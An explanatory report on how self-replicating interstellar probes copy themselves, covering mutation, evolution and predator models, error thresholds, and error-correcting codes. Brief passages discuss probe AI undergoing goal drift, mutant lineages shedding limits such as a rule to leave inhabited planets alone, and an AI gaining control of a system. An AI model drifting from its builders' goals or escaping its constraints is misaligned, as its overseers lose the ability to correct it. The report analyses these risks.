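# Copying accuracy and launch haste in self-replicating space probes

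## How a probe would copy itself, and where errors can enter

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material it finds there, and sends the copies on to further stars. Its appeal is that the launcher (a state, a company, an AI system or a whole civilization) pays for only a few seed probes, and their descendants explore or settle the rest of the galaxy. A seed probe and all its descendants form a lineage, and each round of copying is a generation. The drawback is that every later probe is built in a factory that nobody from home will ever inspect, and a mistake in one probe can pass to all of its descendants.

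Many writers call these machines "von Neumann probes", after the mathematician John von Neumann, but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he ever connected self-replication with interstellar travel. They credit the first proposal in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib, in 1974. Arbib imagined machines that would assemble themselves from interstellar gas and reproduce each time they had travelled a set distance from home, and asked, "What if they start to mutate?" The physicist Frank Tipler later made the idea famous by arguing that the absence of such probes shows that no other civilization exists, a claim the astronomer Carl Sagan disputed. Von Neumann did work out the logic of copying, and this largely determines which mistakes a lineage inherits.

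### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s von Neumann was puzzling over a difference between machines and organisms. A factory turns out things simpler than itself, while organisms produce offspring as complicated as they are and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. He wanted to know what a machine would need in order to do the same. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, lays out the answer, which has four components:

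- a constructor, A, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description symbol by symbol, with no regard to its meaning;
- a controller, C, which sets the other two to work in the right order;
- a stored description of all three, written Φ(A + B + C). In a probe this is the blueprint: the data for its designs, its software and its goals.

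In each copying cycle, the controller feeds the blueprint to the copier, which makes three copies and destroys the original. The constructor reads one copy as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller, using up that copy in the process. The controller then gives the second copy to the new machine and keeps the third. One (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C) has now become two, and both can repeat the cycle.

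Von Neumann's design uses the blueprint twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of symbols to be copied without being interpreted. A blueprint that had to include a full picture of itself would need a picture of that picture, and so on without end. His blueprint therefore describes only the machinery, and the copier gives the new machine its own set of instructions. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work on self-reproducing machines, compares this to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy a manual itself built from Lego. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they translate into proteins and also duplicate. Von Neumann worked out his design before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

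Suppose the machine also carries some equipment, D, that plays no part in copying, such as a camera or a rule about what to do on finding an inhabited planet. A cosmic ray strikes the blueprint and changes the entry for D into an entry for D′. The parent works as before, because its own D is already built. Its offspring is built with D′ and carries the altered blueprint, and it passes both on. This is a mutation, an unintended change in the blueprint that later copies inherit. A scratch on the parent's hull is not inherited, because the constructor builds the offspring's hull from the blueprint.

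Most random changes to the entries for A, B or C leave the next generation unable to reproduce, so that branch of the lineage ends. Anyone launching a probe should therefore worry about mutations that leave the copying machinery working but change something else.

The rule about the scratched hull doesn't always hold, though. Von Neumann's machine floats among an unlimited supply of finished, identical parts, but a real probe has to make its own parts with tools that an earlier probe made. A worn lathe can cut a slightly crooked lathe, which cuts a worse one, so later probes inherit the fault even though the blueprint is still perfect. Simulations are a poor guide to this kind of error. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out, a self-copying computer program copies its description but not the means of producing it, because the computer already provides them.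 Von Neumann's design also left out fuel, energy and self-repair.

### Freitas's 1980 probe

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) was the first detailed attempt to turn this logic into engineering. Freitas enlarged Daedalus, a probe that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed to fly past Barnard's Star, so that it could stop at its destination and reproduce. He offered the design to show that such a probe was plausible, not as a construction plan, and assumed space and manufacturing technology about ten times better than that of his day.

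The probe weighs 10.7 million tonnes with its tanks full, and all but about 560,000 tonnes of that is fusion fuel. It cruises at 12 per cent of the speed of light, reaches Barnard's Star in roughly fifty years, brakes, and goes into orbit around a small moon of a gas giant. There it sets down a 443-tonne starter package of nine types of robot, including miners, chemical refineries, metalworkers and assemblers. Balloon-borne factories collect fuel from the gas giant's atmosphere.

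For its first 500 years, the package makes more machinery of its own kind, growing by about 1.3 per cent a year until it has become a factory of 346,000 tonnes, nearly 800 times its original mass. The factory then takes another 500 years to build one new probe, for which it must process some 60 billion tonnes of ore. The usual figure of 500 years per copy therefore applies to a mature factory, and the first copy takes about 1,000 years. Freitas calculated that the starter package would need 390,000 years to build a new probe without first growing into a factory.

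Freitas gave the probe separate defences against copying errors in its data and its hardware. The starter package carries the blueprint, about nine trillion bits (a little over a terabyte), in six separate memory stores. Three stay near the factory. Whenever the factory's computers need instructions, they read two of these at random and check the third if the two disagree. Robots bury the other three stores on the far side of the moon in case of disaster. Before a new probe leaves, the factory writes six new stores from at least three of the old ones, so a damaged bit would be copied only if the same bit were damaged in two stores.

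Robots called Verifiers check the hardware by sampling ore, chemicals and finished parts and testing whether they fall within tolerance. Freitas's first rough estimate is that Verifiers make up about 0.1% of the factory's mass. The starter package carries none, so the factory has to build them with the same tools whose output they will test.

### How close engineers are

No machine today makes a complete copy of itself from raw material. Several have copied themselves from prepared parts, starting in the 1950s, when experimenters built self-copying chains of wooden blocks and self-assembling trains on a model railway. *Robotic Budding* (2026) continues a line of laboratory work that includes modular robots from 2005 and 2007 and "reconfigurable organisms" from 2021. We can learn about the logic of assembly from these demonstrations, but little about mining and manufacture. A probe would have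 to do both because, as Freitas remarked of the machines of his own time, it could not expect to find its parts lying about.

Opinions differ widely on how close we are to building a self-replicating probe. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, is the leading optimist. Ellery's group has 3D-printed electric motors, which could be made from materials available in every star system, and has identified a way to print simple neural-network circuits from similar materials. Together, motors and electronics would provide much of what a robot needs. Ellery also thinks modern methods would simplify Freitas's design, for instance by using 3D printing for some of the fabrication and assembly.

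Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, draws on a career in industrial process engineering and is much less hopeful. On Earth, separating useful elements from crushed rock relies on gravity, water or air, and an asteroid has almost none of these. Smelting needs furnace linings, which themselves have to be made in a furnace. Another problem is closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. The best-known study of a self-replicating factory came out of a 1980 NASA summer programme and was published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982). It proposed a factory on the Moon and, by Marinko's account, assumed closure of 90 to 96 per cent, with the rest supplied from Earth. The rest includes the parts that are hardest to make, such as computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation, and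 a probe at another star could not get these from Earth.

Marinko does not think that physics forbids such a probe, and asks critics to reply with a worked-out process for even one metal. Ellery's printed motors are real progress, but they are only components and do not meet that challenge, so calling such a probe "imminent" looks premature. The ambition has at least reached industry. According to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026), Musk has also claimed that Tesla's Optimus robot will be the first machine of this kind.

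### What can stay true, and when anyone can check

Replication fidelity means how closely a copy matches its original, and arguments about it often go wrong because the word covers three different things.

Data fidelity is how accurately the blueprint is copied. It is the easiest kind of fidelity to define, because a computer can count the bits that differ between the original and the copy. Hardware fidelity concerns the machinery. No two bearings are identical, so the test is whether each one is within tolerance and whether the instruments that measure it are still accurate.

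Goal fidelity concerns what the probe pursues. Its goals are stored partly as software in the blueprint, but they also depend on how its computers behave. A probe that must run a factory unaided for a thousand years needs computers that plan, learn and cope with surprises. Freitas modelled his on those of Daedalus, which were meant to operate alone for decades while "varying the operational goals embedded in its own software". Such a machine could come to pursue something new even if every bit of its blueprint stayed the same. This report uses "goal drift" for any change in what a probe pursues, whatever the cause. Freitas's memory stores would not detect drift that left the blueprint unchanged. His Verifiers guard against mismanagement by the computers, but they test only the factory's output, and a factory can make excellent parts for the wrong purpose. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures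 of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, accepts that a probe needs highly capable AI and adds that its builders must constrain that AI to prevent harm.

Showing that data can survive being copied a million times therefore doesn't establish that the lathes will stay accurate, and even accurate lathes don't determine what the factory is used for.

Verification, the checking of code, hardware and goals, can happen before a seed probe leaves or each time a probe makes a copy. Before launch, the builders are present and can still scrap the design. Freitas considered the most thorough version, which is to release a starter package in the home solar system and watch it complete the whole cycle. The launcher could then fix the design, but would have to wait about a thousand years for the test to finish. At later copies, the probe has to do the checking itself. This adds little time in Freitas's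 design, where transferring the entire contents of a memory store takes around 250 hours and construction takes 500 years.

Neither check can replace the other. A rehearsal at home cannot catch an error caused by a cosmic ray in the fortieth generation, and comparing each copy with its parent cannot catch a fault that was already in the seed probe, because both will have it. Accurate copying makes this second problem worse because it preserves the launcher's mistakes.

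All of this takes time, and a launcher may feel rushed. Ellery argues that whoever expands into the galaxy first can occupy it without competition. In Freitas's figures, the flight between stars takes only about 5 per cent of each cycle, so a lineage's pace depends mostly on how fast its factories work. A launcher who did the full rehearsal would start about one generation behind a rival who skipped it. Would a launcher in a race still take the time for accuracy and checking, and if not, what would eventually fill the galaxy?

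Writers take four views of the problem. Some argue that copying errors and natural selection will eventually turn probe lineages into something their launchers never planned. Others argue that error-correcting codes, which store data with extra symbols so that a machine can find and restore damaged ones, can make mutation too rare to matter. A third group expects builders to trade manufacturing accuracy for speed, at the risk that each generation works less well than the last until copying stops. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, re-examines recent claims that self-replicating probes must fail after some number of generations. A fourth group predicts that competition will lead builders to launch seed probes before anyone has finished checking them.

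## The view that probe lineages will mutate and evolve

Worries about mutation grew out of a debate over whether other civilizations exist. Tipler's *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980) argued that they do not. Once a single probe had copied itself at another star, its descendants would cover the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species", according to a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Tipler estimated that this would take about 300 million years. Since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, he argued, probes from any older civilization should have reached us long ago.

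Tipler did not think the price of the first few probes would deter anyone. In a reply to critics in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters in Physics Today from March 1982, he estimated that a thousand-ton probe travelling at 30 kilometres a second would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars, assuming fuel was priced like gasoline. Later writers have mostly shortened the timetable, some to ten million years or less.

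Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they assumed much faster copying than Tipler had and calculated that unrestrained probes would by now have consumed a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw material. They argued that a civilization able to build such probes would never do so, because it would see that they might mutate, multiply without limit and destroy their makers. On this view, we see no probes because civilizations are prudent enough not to build them.

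The alarm depends little on which copying rate is right. The descendants of a probe as heavy as Freitas's would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way after a little over a hundred doublings. Travel time would slow the process long before then, but any launcher who wants some of the galaxy left over is relying on a limit to copying, and each new probe must inherit that limit intact.

Sagan and Newman's claim about prudence is weaker than their claim about mutation. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations are not unified in purpose, and that once the technology is good enough, a few people in a single civilization could launch a fleet whatever everyone else had agreed. The claim about mutation doesn't depend on anyone being prudent. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford had already made it in the 1982 letters, writing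 that "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction". He thought cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines, and that some might change their motivations, compete with the home world for materials or even come back to attack it. He expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (very roughly a thousand light years).

Tipler also saw this danger. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) reports his answer that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so deep that no mutated copy could ever function. Wiley also compares the risk with that of cancer. Settling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one per star, whereas a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a tumour. If probes were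 only as reliable as cells, the risk of a runaway somewhere in the galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

The comparison with cells helps correct the idea that 100 billion is a hopelessly large number, but it assumes that a probe copies itself as reliably as a cell. Nobody has shown this for a machine that has to smelt its own metal. A runaway probe can also keep starting new branches light years from anything that might stop it, whereas a tumour dies with the patient.

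### What natural selection needs

Evolution by natural selection can happen in machines as well as organisms. It requires only that copies resemble their parents, that some of the differences between them are heritable, and that some of those heritable differences affect how many copies each one leaves. Von Neumann's scheme provides heredity by design, and a cosmic ray that changes the blueprint provides variation. The launcher's own precautions create the opportunity for unequal copying.

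Suppose the blueprint contains a rule that each probe builds two offspring and then stops. In one probe out of a hundred, a mutation damages the rule so that the probe builds three, and its descendants inherit the damage. If every probe finds an unclaimed star, the newest generation twelve generations later contains 531,441 descendants of the mutant and 405,504 descendants of the other 99 probes combined. The mutant's descendants become the majority because their limit on reproduction is looser, although they are no faster, cleverer or better built than the other probes.

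The argument is stronger than a general remark that accidents happen, because although errors may strike at random, the ones that loosen limits on copying spread. Such errors can arise in many ways, while a mutation that gives a probe a new ability depends on many things going right. If a mutation instead tightens the limit, so that a probe builds only one offspring, that probe's branch shrinks to a tiny share of the whole.

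A reader of Centauri Dreams compared probes to domestic animals, which stay tame only because people keep selecting them for tameness. After launch, nobody selects among the probes in a lineage unless the probes do it themselves.

The Darwinian argument describes what happens after a probe acquires a heritable mutation and can still reproduce, but not how often such mutations arise. If error-correcting codes can make them rare enough, one may never occur, and the argument would be correct but would not apply to any actual probe.

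### Mutants that eat their relatives

Once the nearby stars are taken, cannibalizing other probes becomes an attractive way for mutants to make copies, because a finished probe is a large stock of metal that has already been mined and refined. In the 1982 letters, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that some probes would eventually do this. It would take only a breakdown in the mechanism that lets probes recognize their own kind. The Nadjs argued from thermodynamics that a perfectly reliable mechanism would require infinite energy. That may be so, but a launcher needs only one that keeps working until the galaxy is settled.

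Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand developed the idea in *Astrobiology* (2005) as another explanation for the missing probes: predators would evolve and keep the numbers down. Forgan tested this with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations of predators and prey. Leaving out some of the subscripts, the equations for a single star are:

dR/dt = b₁R(1 − R/K) − d₁RP + arrivals − departures

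dP/dt = b₂RP − d₂P + arrivals − departures

R is the number of prey probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands. The left-hand side of each line is the rate at which that number changes. Prey multiply at the rate b₁, slowing as their number approaches K, the largest the star's resources can support. They lose members to predators at a rate that depends on the product RP, because the more there are of either, the more often they meet. Predators gain members from the same meetings at the rate b₂ and break down at the rate d₂. The last two terms represent movement between stars.

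Forgan placed 500 stars between 7 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre, a region that may suit life, and linked them by the shortest network that connects them all. He started predator and prey probes at one star and let them spread. In the simplest runs, the two populations rose and fell in shrinking cycles of about nine million years until they settled down. With very little traffic between stars, settling took 200 to 400 million years. When Forgan let growth rates or resources differ from star to star, the total populations kept fluctuating. Prey survived in large numbers in every case, and he concluded that predators are "weak at best" as an explanation for why we see no alien probes.

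Solving the equations for a steady state shows what "large" means. If we ignore traffic, the number of prey settles at d₂/b₂, which doesn't depend on K. Forgan set both rates to 1, which gives 1,000 prey and about 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey. Predation has removed 95 per cent of the prey, but this doesn't help Chyba and Hand's argument, because a thousand probes around every star would still be enough to find.

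But the conclusion depends on those rates, which nobody knows. If predators were a thousand times better at catching and digesting prey, the same formulas would give about one prey probe per star and less than one predator. Smooth equations are not much of a guide to numbers that small, since a population can die out. Forgan also starts with predators already present, so his model doesn't estimate how likely they are to evolve.

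### Mutants that can also mine

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a more basic problem. Forgan's predators live entirely on other probes, as foxes live on rabbits. But a mutant probe is descended from machines that could mine asteroids, and there is no particular reason why the mutation that makes it a cannibal should also make it forget how to mine. They wrote x for the number of original probes and y for the number of mutants, and proposed:

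dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The terms mean the following:

- αx is the growth of the originals from ordinary resources, after subtracting those that break down.
- βxy is the number of originals that mutants eat.
- Bx is the number of originals that turn into mutants. It leaves the first line and enters the second.
- δxy is the number of mutants built from eaten originals.
- γy is the number of mutants that break down.
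- Ay is the number of mutants built from ordinary resources. Forgan's model has no such term.

Chen and colleagues assume that α is larger than B, so originals multiply faster than they mutate, and that A is larger than γ, so mutants can keep up their numbers by mining alone. In their main example, α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01. The units are arbitrary, since the pattern is what matters.

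The first line factors as x(α − B − βy), so the originals increase only while the bracket is positive, which with these numbers means while y is below 1.98. In Forgan's model, predators that have eaten most of the prey begin to starve, y falls and the prey recover. Here the mutants grow even with no originals left to eat, at the rate A − γ, or 0.75. Their number therefore passes 1.98 and keeps rising, and the originals dwindle towards zero.

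The mutation doesn't have to keep happening, either. Chen and colleagues got the same outcome when they set B to zero, so that mutants arise only once.

Mutation does little to reduce the total number of probes. Without mutation, the originals would have grown at a rate of 1, so mutants growing at 0.75 take about a third longer to double. Probes still fill the galaxy, and predation even more clearly fails to explain why they are missing. The result is much less comforting for a launcher than Forgan's, because mutants can settle the galaxy in place of the original probes. Chen and colleagues expect this replacement to happen repeatedly, as each successful mutant becomes the original for the next.

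Their equations treat all the probes as one well-mixed population, but a galaxy is not well mixed. Wiley had pointed out some years earlier that a predator has to catch its prey. Probes leave home in all directions at top speed, and predators that arise on the eastern side have to stop and build copies as other probes do, so they cannot overtake the probes heading west. The predators can still block the territory behind them, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". They catch up only when the originals reach the edge of the galaxy and can go no farther.

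Wiley assumed that the shadow would stay empty, because predators would have no reason to go where there was no prey. Chen and colleagues' mutants can mine, so they would settle it themselves. If the two models are combined, the originals would reach some of the galaxy first and mutants would reach the rest, then move into the originals' share from behind. The earlier the first successful mutant appears, the less the originals would claim first. A mutant in the third generation could take a large part of the galaxy, while one that appears near the end of the expansion would find most stars occupied and have to win them one at a time.

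### Should a mutant switch itself off?

An obvious precaution is a kill code that makes a new probe stop gathering resources or shut down if it differs too much from the original design. Cells do something similar when they self-destruct because they cannot repair damage to their DNA. Chen and colleagues advise against a kill code, writing that "the best strategy is not to program anything".

They reason that a kill code links the system that recognizes other probes as kin to the system that gathers resources, so a single mutation could disrupt both. The mutant might no longer recognize the originals and no longer be able to mine, so it would survive only by eating them. This is the case A = 0, where the probes behave like the foxes and rabbits again. Their numbers cycle or level off, and rapid growth ends. If the systems are separate, a cannibal will probably still be able to mine. It will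 outcompete the originals and keep growing exponentially, which Chen and colleagues describe as the behaviour a probe builder wants.

That outcome satisfies a launcher who cares only that there are probes everywhere. A launcher who cares what the probes do when they arrive has lost the galaxy if other machines have eaten all the probes it sent. For that launcher, the outcome that Chen and colleagues warn against looks rather good by comparison, because some originals survive. In one of their examples, the mutants cannot mine and break down very easily, as they might if a damaged kill code still half worked, and the populations settle at about 47,600 originals and 2 mutants. The death rate in that example is extreme, but even with the ordinary rate, the two kinds hover around equal numbers.

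The warning about linked systems is sensible engineering, and there may be ways to build a kill code that avoids the link. But Chen and colleagues don't estimate how likely the double failure is, and they give little weight to the cases in which the code works and the mutant stops. Their advice follows from valuing spread over faithfulness, and a launcher with the opposite priority could accept their mathematics and still install the kill code.

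### Where selection loses its grip

All these models assume that a successful mutant passes on its new design intact, but it may not, because its descendants mutate too. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for selection to preserve anything, a limit now called the error threshold.

Take a blueprint of L symbols, and let u be the chance of miscopying each one. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u) multiplied by itself L times, or (1 − u)^L. If the intact blueprint leaves σ times as many offspring as its damaged versions, it persists only while

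σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or roughly, while uL is less than the natural logarithm of σ.

With a blueprint of 1,000 symbols and a twofold advantage, the limit is about 0.7 errors per copy. Above that rate, copying errors destroy intact blueprints faster than their advantage can replace them. The population may keep growing, but it becomes a mix of mutants and the original design is lost.

Longer blueprints need greater accuracy. If every one of the nine trillion bits in Freitas's blueprint mattered, a twofold advantage would protect it only if fewer than about one bit in 13 trillion went wrong per copy. This is a problem for a careless launcher and also for the more elaborate predictions about evolving probes. A sophisticated hunter with new sensors and tactics would need a long, exact blueprint too, and a lineage that copies too inaccurately to preserve its launcher's blueprint would not preserve that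 one either. Complicated new abilities can evolve only if copying introduces some errors, but few enough that the abilities survive once they appear.

This objection does not apply to a broken limit on copying. Further random errors will rarely repair the limit, so it will usually stay broken even if copying is inaccurate. Probes that lose their restraints are therefore a more plausible danger than probes that evolve into sophisticated new predators.

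The mutation rate also affects which designs win. One type of probe might leave three offspring per generation, but any mutation kills the offspring that carries it. A second type might leave only two, but three-quarters of its mutations are harmless. If one offspring in ten mutates, the first type leaves 2.7 survivors on average and the second 1.95, so the first wins. If six in ten mutate, the first leaves 1.2 and the second 1.7, so the second wins. The two are equal at four in ten. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as a landscape, in which the first design stands on a sharp peak, where any step leads down, and the second on a lower plateau.

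Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001). They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the program that evolved at the low rate copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two programs in each of those pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and in all 12 the faster program lost once the rate was high enough.

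If copying is error-prone, the fastest-copying probe will not necessarily take over the galaxy, because a fast mutant that errors easily break can lose to a slower relative that tolerates them. This should only partly reassure a launcher, since a design that tolerates errors keeps copying itself after its blueprint has changed, and some changes that don't affect copying may damage other behavior. For example, such a lineage could lose a rule about leaving inhabited planets alone and still produce just as many offspring.

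*Does Self-Replication Imply Evolvability?* (2015), by Thomas LaBar and colleagues, reports another Avida experiment, a search of 3 billion randomly generated programs that found 170 able to copy themselves. Most of the 170 could evolve but some could not, so at least in Avida, a replicator is likely but not certain to be able to evolve. The proportions may not hold for probes, because the programs were short and random, the computer did the equivalent of manufacturing for them, and the experimenters supplied the mutations. But the programs that could not evolve show that heredity and variation may not be enough for evolution if no available mutation improves a replicator, and an engineer might deliberately look for a design like that.

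### Would a lineage choose to stay mutable?

According to another argument, replicators will keep mutating even where near-perfect copying is possible. A complicated replicator is made up of smaller parts whose interests only partly coincide, and each part does better if the others can change to suit it. While power is fairly evenly spread, no part can stop the others from changing, so the whole stays somewhat changeable. This leads to the prediction that any mutation rate above zero will tend to rise until it reaches a level that suits the circumstances. The exception is a system in which one part, such as a dictator or an AI, gains control and copies its own pattern over all the others.

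This may describe a society fairly well, and perhaps a galaxy full of probes that trade and bargain. It fits a single blueprint less well. Genes can sometimes spread at the expense of their genome, but if a machine copies the blueprint from end to end, no section can get copied more often than the rest.

The usual reply is that error-correcting codes avoid the problem altogether. With a suitable code, a blueprint stored at twice its original length can lose almost half its symbols and still be restored exactly, and stronger codes might prevent any error from slipping through before the end of the universe. Selection could raise the mutation rate only by favouring a variant that copies less carefully, and no such variant would ever appear. People who find the original argument persuasive can accept all this and still be alarmed by it, because if the seed probes carried the wrong goals, evolution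 would never remove those goals.

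## The view that error-correcting codes can stop mutation

A probe's blueprint is a string of ones and zeros, and engineers already know how to send such strings through noise and recover them exactly. In *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), Ellery (2024) treats inheritance as a communications channel. The parent transmits its blueprint, the offspring receives it, and an error-correcting code fixes the errors that noise causes on the way. Ellery argues that with enough coding, builders can prevent mutation "to any arbitrary degree". By contrast, writers who expect probes to mutate mostly assume that a self-copying machine will behave like a living thing.

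The argument began with Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), which proposed using self-replicating machines to build lunar infrastructure, with several layers of protection against runaway copying. Some of these relied on withholding supplies, such as salt from Earth. Ellery accepts in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022) that withholding supplies would not work on an interstellar probe, which leaves error-correcting codes as the remaining protection.

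In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a different question, whether an institution run by AI could keep the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. They argue that error correction would make changes to the stored record of those goals extremely unlikely, even if the institution settled the galaxy, because more error correction can make up for longer distances and times.

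### Copies that vote

Repetition is the simplest error-correcting code. A probe stores each bit three times and, on reading it, goes with the majority. Suppose each copy has a probability p of being wrong, and errors strike the copies independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has the probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p² when p is small.

If a probe carries three copies of its blueprint and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error rate of one in a million falls to about 3 in a trillion. In Freitas's blueprint of nine trillion bits, this would reduce the number of wrong bits from 9 million to about 27. With five copies, the vote fails only when at least three are wrong at the same bit, so an error rate of p falls to about 10p³. The chance of even one wrong bit in the whole blueprint is then about 1 in 11,000.

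Ellery and Forethought both think accurate copying requires few resources, because each extra pair of copies adds a fixed amount of storage but makes errors hundreds of thousands of times rarer.

### Cheaper codes

Repetition is still wasteful, because each extra bit protects only one bit of data. In a Reed-Solomon code, which the Voyager probes used to send data to Earth, every check symbol helps protect a whole block.

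A simple error-correcting code uses a straight line. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 5. The code plots them at positions 1 and 2, draws the line through them, and reads off its height at positions 3 and 4, which gives 7 and 9. It stores all four numbers. If the 7 later changes to an 8, only one straight line passes through three of the four points, and its height at position 3 is 7, the correct value. The two extra numbers are enough to find and correct any single error among the four, including an error in the extra numbers.

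The version that spacecraft use, written (255,223), replaces the line with a more complicated curve. It works on bytes, which are groups of eight bits, with a special arithmetic in which every result is a byte. The 223 bytes of data determine the curve, and 32 further points on it serve as check bytes. Two different curves of this kind share at most 222 points, so any two valid blocks differ in at least 33 of their 255 bytes. A block with up to 16 wrong bytes is therefore closer to the original than to any other valid block, and the decoder can restore it.

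The check bytes add only 14 per cent to the length of the data, whereas keeping three copies adds 200 per cent. If random damage affects one byte in a thousand, the chance that a block has 17 or more bad bytes is about 1 in 10²⁵. Freitas's blueprint would fill about 5 billion blocks, so about one in 2,000 trillion copies of the blueprint would contain an unrepairable block. Even then, the decoder would nearly always mark the block as unreadable instead of silently changing it, and the probe could avoid a mutation by fetching that block from another store.

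Shannon's noisy-channel theorem gives the minimum length that such protection must add to a message. For a long enough message, there is a code that makes errors as rare as anyone likes while lengthening the message by a fixed factor, which depends only on how noisy the channel is. The factor is about 1.012 if one bit in a thousand flips at random, and about 1.9 if one in ten does. The best modern codes come close to this limit, as Forethought notes.

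Builders can also nest one code inside another. They can store a bit three times, treat the three copies as a single unit, and then store three of those units, which takes nine copies in all. The outer vote fails only if two units fail, so the error rate becomes 3(3p²)², or 27p⁴. If p is one in a million, that is about 3 in 10²³.

Spacecraft use two codes, one inside the other. The inner one, a convolutional code, computes check bits continuously from the most recent data and removes most of the scattered errors. When it fails, it tends to corrupt several neighbouring bytes at once. The outer Reed-Solomon code handles such bursts well because it counts a wrong byte as one error, however many of its bits are wrong. Engineers can also spread the bytes of each block across the storage medium, so that a long scratch damages many blocks slightly instead of ruining one.

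Ellery proposes extra layers of coding for the most critical instructions, such as how many offspring to make. This is sensible because probes that lose their limit on copying are the mutants most likely to spread.

### Repairing data before the damage builds up

Any code can correct only a limited amount of damage at once, and damage accumulates. If the share of bad bytes in the Reed-Solomon example rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the chance that a block is beyond repair rises from 1 in 10²⁵ to about 1 in 700 million. At one bad byte in twenty, the code fails on about one block in seven. A probe therefore has to reread its blueprint at regular intervals, correct it and write back a clean version, well before the damage reaches the code's limit.

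With regular repairs, data can last a very long time. One error rate for ordinary computer memory works out at about 1.5 wrong bits per 100 billion per day. Suppose a computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. For a petabyte of data, nearly 900 times as much as Freitas's blueprint, a billion years would have the following effects:

- With one copy, each bit flips five or six times on average, and nothing readable remains.
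- With three copies, about 2 million bits end up wrong.
- With five copies, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that every bit is still right.

Majority votes within one computer do not help if an accident destroys the computer, so the data should also be stored in several places. If five sites each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing their data on any given day, and robots restore lost data within a day, the chance that all five copies are ever missing at once in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent.

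Five copies at each of five sites makes 25 copies. For Freitas's blueprint, they would take up about 28 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. At his rate of 250 hours per store, writing all 25 one after another would take less than nine months. Building the probe takes 500 years, so a launcher in a hurry would save almost no time by leaving out the codes.

Memory in interstellar space would receive more radiation than memory on Earth. But even if this made errors a thousand times more common, a blueprint the size of Freitas's, stored in seven copies and repaired daily, would have only about 6 chances in a million of acquiring a wrong bit in a billion years.

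The probe's ability to keep replacing memory chips as they wear out is less certain. No code can recover data from a store that has faded completely. Forethought considers an institution that can get new hardware from a whole industrial civilization, but a probe has to make its own chips.

### When the computers make mistakes too

This assumes that the machinery for reading the copies and counting the votes works perfectly, but in a real probe it is as likely to fail as any other part. Von Neumann addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics* (1952), a study of how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts.

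His basic part has three inputs and one output, and the output follows the majority of the inputs. Suppose the part itself malfunctions with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability η. If the inputs ought to agree and their errors are independent, the output is wrong with a probability of at most

ε + 3η².

With ε at one in a thousand and η at one in a hundred, the output is wrong at most 0.13 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for each input. More rounds of voting can bring this close to 0.1 per cent but never below it, because the last voter can always malfunction. If the errors are not independent, von Neumann could guarantee only a limit of ε + 3η, or 3.1 per cent, which is worse than the inputs. Errors could then accumulate at every step of a long calculation.

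Voting also fails if the parts are too unreliable. When ε is one in six or more, repeated voting moves the output's chance of being wrong towards 50 per cent. Von Neumann's first full design needed parts that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. It also roughly tripled the hardware for each additional step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion times as many parts, which he called impractical.

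Von Neumann's better method, multiplexing, carries each bit on a bundle of N wires. The bit is a one if nearly all of them are on and a zero if nearly all are off. After each operation, the machine shuffles the wires and takes majority votes in groups of three. If 10 per cent of the wires are wrong, one round of voting reduces this to 2.8 per cent and a second to 0.23 per cent, not counting any errors that the voters themselves add. The shuffling is essential because wires that branch from the same source share its errors and would otherwise end up in the same voting group.

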